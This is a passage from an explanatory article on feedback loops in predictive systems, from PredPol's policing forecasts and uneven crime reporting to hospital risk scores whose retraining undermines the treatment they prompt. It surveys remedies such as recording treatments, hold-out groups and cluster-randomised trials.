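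The Markup (2021), a news organisation, examined PredPol forecasts for 38 cities and counties, from a collection of more than seven million that the company had left exposed on the web. It found that the software had disproportionately targeted poorer neighbourhoods and those with more Black and Latino residents. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could differences in crime or in how often residents report it.

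### When the reports are uneven

Akpinar and colleagues simulated a system in Bogotá that learned only from victims' reports. In a 2014 survey, the share of victims who reported the crime to the police ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's districts. If two districts had equal crime but reporting rates of 13% and 28%, the first would appear to have 32% of their combined crime and the second 68%.

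"The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems" simulated crimes in Bogotá to match a victimization survey, removed the unreported ones and trained an algorithm like PredPol's on the rest. Usaquén, the district with the most victims per resident and the lowest reporting rate, received a fifth of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported crimes, received 26% too many. Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the correct number, but often put them in the wrong places within a district.

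Patrols did not affect the data in this simulation, so the errors came entirely from the outside signal. Ensign and colleagues' correction would not remove these errors because it assumes that residents everywhere report crime at its true rate.

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated police discovering crimes drawn from real Baltimore records. Each officer in a neighbourhood had a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, so on average one officer would find 50% of the crimes, two would find 75% and three 87.5%. Each additional officer finds fewer new crimes, which limits the runaway feedback, because police cannot discover more crimes than occur. In half of the eight settings, residents also reported 40% of crimes.

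Over 300 days, PredPol's algorithm was on average more accurate than hot-spot maps, which show where past crimes were densest. It also spread patrols more fairly in most settings. But patrols became more unequal between neighbourhoods in all eight settings with PredPol, in six with maps of the last month's crimes, and in three with maps based on a longer history. Banning the software would therefore not end the feedback if police went back to maps of recent crime.

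The direction of the racial bias depended on which crimes were used to train PredPol's algorithm. Training on aggravated assaults shifted patrols towards Black neighbourhoods, while training on all crimes mostly shifted them towards white ones. The simulation assumes that recorded crimes are all the crimes in the city and leaves out deterrence, so it cannot show which Baltimore neighbourhoods have too many patrols.

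### What cities and the EU did

Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol in April 2020, citing its cost. Two months later Santa Cruz, California, one of PredPol's first customers, banned predictive policing. The company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban generally does not cover forecasts about places, such as PredPol's.

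## Hospital risk scores that change the outcomes they predict

Hospitals want doctors who see a risk score to prevent the harm it predicts. If a model warns that a patient with a severe infection will soon go into shock, doctors can give fluids and drugs at once, which may prevent it. The patient's record then shows danger signs followed by a good outcome. Anyone who later checks the warning against the record will count it as a false alarm, and a model retrained on many such records will learn that the danger signs matter less than they do.

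Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* that the models that prompt the most successful treatments may look the least accurate. Doctors who see many apparent false alarms may then stop trusting a model that is saving lives.

### A score that cannot be right

Suppose patients with a certain profile have a 40% risk of a complication without treatment. Treatment halves the risk, and doctors treat everyone whose score is at least 30%. The first model is trained on untreated patients and gives a score of 40%, so doctors treat these patients and only 20% have the complication. The next model is trained on those records and gives a score of 20%, so doctors stop treating and the rate returns to 40%. The scores keep alternating between 40% and 20%, and patients go without a treatment they need under every second model.

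No single score is correct once doctors act on it, because any score of 30% or more leads to a rate of 20%, and any lower score leads to a rate of 40%. As in lending, a stable model may not exist when people respond abruptly. Retraining on all past records would steady the score, as it did for the bank, but the score would settle around 30%, so doctors would treat these patients only about half the time.

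In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) considered the case where doctors do more for a patient the higher the score. They assumed that each new model fits the latest records perfectly. Exactly one score then matches the patient's risk after doctors have acted on it. The feedback is negative, as with the traffic forecasts. If it is weak enough, the scores settle. If b is below −1 at the correct score, they eventually alternate between two values, much as in the threshold example.

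Even a score that settles can be a bad guide to treatment. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors adjust the treatment to the score, the score might settle at 30%, because doctors respond to that score with a mild treatment that brings the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient needed the full treatment, and the doctor can't tell that from the score.

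Better statistical methods don't solve this problem, and Liley and colleagues showed that such methods can make the updated model worse. A more accurate first score directs treatment to the right patients, which changes more outcomes, so the next training set reflects patients' untreated risks less accurately.

### Patients who lose care because of a prediction

The feedback becomes self-fulfilling when doctors withhold treatment from patients with poor predicted outcomes. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with a predicted survival chance of at least 10%. A limit is reasonable because the machine is scarce and often causes complications. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. These patients die without ECMO,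 and the retrained model then predicts a 0% chance for patients like them.

ECMO might meanwhile improve enough to save some of these patients, but the hospital would not find out because it no longer tries ECMO on them. Police have the same problem of selective observation when they don't learn about places they never patrol.

The underlying mistake is to treat a patient's prognosis as a measure of how much treatment would help. A poor prognosis sometimes means that treatment is futile, and doctors use prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer partly to spare patients a burdensome therapy that would not help them. But patients with a poor prognosis can also be the ones who benefit most from treatment.

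### Accuracy can improve while patients do worse

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) proves that a harmful model's predictions can become more accurate after a hospital starts using it, so the hospital can't rely on a drop in accuracy to detect the harm. The paper measures accuracy by the *AUC*, the chance that a model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

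One example is a cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage disease and wants to treat fewer of them. It decides to treat only the patients most likely to survive six months, as predicted by a model from how fast their tumours grow. Patients with fast-growing tumours have a worse prognosis, so they no longer receive radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited.

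Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 60% of them survive six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with radiotherapy and 20% without it. When the centre adopts the model, overall survival falls from 50% to 40%, while the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71. The AUC rises because patients with fast-growing tumours now die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups.

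The theorem covers a model with a single yes-or-no feature. It requires that doctors previously treated either everyone or no one, that they now treat only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same. Only one group's treatment then changes, and the AUC rises if this widens the gap between the groups. Whether a wider gap is good or bad depends on the situation:

| Predicted outcome | Treated before | Treated now | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
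|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good (survival) | everyone | those likely to do well | harm | benefit |
| Good (survival) | no one | those likely to do well | benefit | harm |
| Bad (heart attack) | everyone | those at high risk | benefit | harm |
| Bad (heart attack) | no one | those at high risk | harm | benefit |

The first row is the radiotherapy example. The last row covers a successful early warning, which makes high-risk patients' outcomes more like those of other patients and so lowers the AUC. A hospital that judged the model by its AUC might therefore withdraw it. In numerical experiments with invented data, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, without assuming extreme treatment effects.

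A model is well calibrated when its predicted rates match the actual rates. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, then it has either changed no one's treatment or changed it only where treatment has no effect. A useful model that starts out well calibrated must therefore become miscalibrated once doctors use it.

A harmful model can also become poorly calibrated after deployment. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% of them now survive. That gap is a warning sign, but the routine response to poor calibration is to retrain the model. The new model predicts 20%, which matches the records, so the warning sign disappears while the harm continues. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise American and European regulators for guidance that asks developers to monitor models after deployment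 but concentrates on predictive performance.

### A simulated intensive care unit

*Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, 2022) simulated these loops with data from 130,000 patients at two hospital systems, in New York and Boston. When a model correctly predicted a death, the simulation changed the record to survival with a fixed probability, between 5% and 75%, to represent a successful intervention.

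In the first scenario, they divided the records into ten consecutive periods. They trained a model to predict death after admission to intensive care, changed some outcomes in the next period, retrained the model, and repeated this through the last period. They always set the alarm threshold to catch 90% of deaths, so a worse model would produce more false alarms.

With the Boston data, preventing 5% of the correctly predicted deaths lowered the model's average *specificity*, the share of survivors for whom it raised no alarm, from 60% to 48%. False alarms rose from 400 to 520 per 1,000 survivors. Most of the loss came in the first round or two of retraining, and the retrained models tended to underestimate risk. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that in the published version of the study, a mortality model lost between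 9% and 39% of its specificity after retraining.

Preventing ten times as many deaths lowered the average specificity only a little further, to 41%, which suggests that something other than prevented deaths caused much of the initial drop. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk would die from neglect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model, and the model catches 90 of those deaths and correctly rates 450 of the 900 survivors as low-risk, for a specificity of 50%. Preventing 5% of the 90 deaths changes 4.5 records, and neglecting 1% of the 450 low-risk patients changes another 4.5. Because the neglected patients look like healthy ones, a model must raise many more alarms to catch 90% of all deaths. The drop measured when 5% of deaths were prevented may therefore exaggerate how much damage successful treatment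 does by itself.

The second scenario tested whether one model can spoil the data for another. Doctors first used a model that predicts kidney injury, and the researchers then trained a new model to predict death. In the new model's training data, 404 of 1,074 deaths had followed a kidney injury within 72 hours. When using the kidney model prevented half of the injuries it correctly predicted, 185 of these deaths disappeared from the records, and the new model's specificity fell from 63% to 54%. The new model's developers might not know that the kidney model had influenced their data.

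In the third scenario, doctors used both models at once. Acting on one prediction changes the patient's condition, so the other prediction may no longer apply. Of 23,053 predictions, this invalidated 259 when doctors acted on 10% of the correct warnings and 12,803 when they acted on 75%. These counts follow from the assumption that any action invalidates the other prediction, though a change in kidney treatment may barely affect a prediction about survival.

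### Scotland's emergency-admission score

Developers in Scotland faced the updating problem with SPARRA (Scottish Patients At Risk of Readmission and Admission), a score that estimates a person's risk of emergency hospital admission within a year. According to Vallejos Group's *Predicting emergency admissions in Scotland*, the national health agency calculates it every month for about 80% of residents. Family doctors can look up their patients' scores and plan extra care for those at high risk.

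Version 3 of the score went into use in 2012–13. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes version 4, which was trained on the records of 4.8 million people from 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see version 3 scores. If doctors gave extra care to patients with high scores, and the care worked, those patients had fewer admissions in the training data than they would have had without it. Version 4 would then underestimate their risk. If it replaced version 3, those patients could lose the extra care that was helping them.

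Version 4 predicted admissions better than version 3. Among the 50,000 people it rated highest, about 4,000 more later had an emergency admission than among version 3's top 50,000. Some of this advantage could come from the feedback, since doctors had a chance to prevent admissions among the people version 3 had flagged.

Liley and colleagues could not measure the effect because they could not observe Scottish health care without version 3. Ideally, they write, doctors would act on the version 3 score first and then look at version 4, which estimates the risk that remains. Since that is impractical, they proposed showing doctors the higher of the two scores. In the threshold example, version 3 would give 40% and version 4 would give 20%, so doctors would see 40% and treat the patient. In tests, ranking and calibration were slightly worse with this method than with version 4 alone.

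The proposal relies on version 3's estimate of untreated risk still being accurate. If better medicine has lowered a patient's risk since 2012, the higher score is out of date. A fifth version would also have to learn from records that both earlier scores had influenced.

Retraining less often is another way to limit the feedback. The health agency kept version 3's formula unchanged for about ten years, giving it new patient data each month. To test whether this would work for the new methods, Liley and colleagues trained a model on data up to May 2014 and applied it at five later dates, the last in May 2017. They found no significant loss of accuracy.

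### Measurements from a live hospital

Most of the evidence that these loops do damage in hospitals comes from theory and simulation. Data from live models are hard to interpret because many other things change at the same time. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, tracked two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. The ratio of actual to predicted returns showed no trend for two and a half years, but may have started to fall in the last year of the study. Either better care or the model going out of date could explain such a fall.

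The other model flags patients at risk of suicidal thoughts or attempts. In its first year, the hospital had to screen about 19 flagged patients to find one who had such thoughts or made an attempt within 30 days. In February 2021, this number rose to well over 100 because the hospital had started using the model on a much broader group of patients, not because of feedback. In the original group, the number was still about 22.

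### Recording treatments

To update a score safely, developers need to know what would have happened to patients without it. One approach is to record each patient's treatment and then predict their outcome with and without that treatment. In the threshold example, such a model would give 20% with treatment and 40% without, and both numbers would stay correct whatever doctors did. The model would also have helped the cancer centre, which needed to know how much each patient would gain from radiotherapy.

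Comparable untreated patients are hard to find. If doctors treat everyone with a score of at least 30%, there are no untreated patients with the same profile. If they leave some untreated, they often have a reason that isn't in the record, such as how frail the patient seemed. Without data from a randomised trial of the treatment, the developer has to assume the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

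Marking the affected patients is easier, but Vaid and colleagues found that it did not fully restore performance. When they gave the model data on whether doctors had acted on an earlier prediction for a patient, it relied too heavily on this data and did worse on new patients. Leaving the affected patients out of the training data removed many of the high-risk cases the model needed to learn from. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid still urges hospitals to start tracking the people whom predictions affect, because altered outcomes stay in the records permanently.

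### Holding out some patients

A hospital can also withhold the score from a randomly chosen group of patients, whom doctors treat as they would have done without it. The next model trains only on this *hold-out group*, so it learns the risk under ordinary care. A larger group gives a better model but leaves more patients without the benefit of a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues write the total cost as

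k₁ · n + k₂(n) · (N − n),

where n of N patients are in the hold-out group. The average cost per patient is k₁ without a score and k₂(n) with a score trained on n patients. They applied this to pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For a region with 400,000 pregnancies in five years, they estimated that the best hold-out group would have about 10,300 women, or 2.6%. (They had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data to estimate how accuracy improves with n.) The best size typically grows with the square root of the population, so a region four times as large would need a group only twice as large.

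They also proved that under certain assumptions, including that untreated risks change over time, no other approach does as well as a hold-out group in a large population. With a hold-out group and suitably frequent updates, the total loss from imperfect predictions grows in proportion to N^(2/3), where N is the population size. If the hospital never updates its model or simply retrains it on all patients, the loss grows at least in proportion to N. When the population is eight times as large, the loss is about four times as high with a hold-out group and at least eight times as high without one.

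The method assumes that doctors treat held-out patients as if the score didn't exist, but they may not if the score has taught them which signs to look for. The larger objection is ethical, because held-out patients give up a benefit so that later patients can have a better score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that without a hold-out group everyone gets a biased score, though they accept that some risks are too serious to leave even one patient without a prediction. They consider the method easier to justify for conditions such as tooth decay. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) examines such cases using the principles of medical ethics, including patients' autonomy and the duty to do no harm.

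### Randomised evaluation

A *cluster-randomised trial*, which Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend, would directly test whether patients are better off with the model, unlike either of these remedies. Researchers randomly choose which doctors or hospitals get the model, then compare how their patients fare. In the radiotherapy example, such a trial would show lower survival at the centres with the model, however good its AUC. It would also be more reliable than comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction, because other treatments may have changed over the same period.

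A trial requires no assumptions about why doctors treat some patients and not others, and the records from its control group can serve as hold-out data for the next version of the model. But trials are expensive, and their results may not apply to hospitals with different patients. Balcarcel and colleagues add that a trial can take several years from planning to publication, by which time the model may need an update and then another trial.
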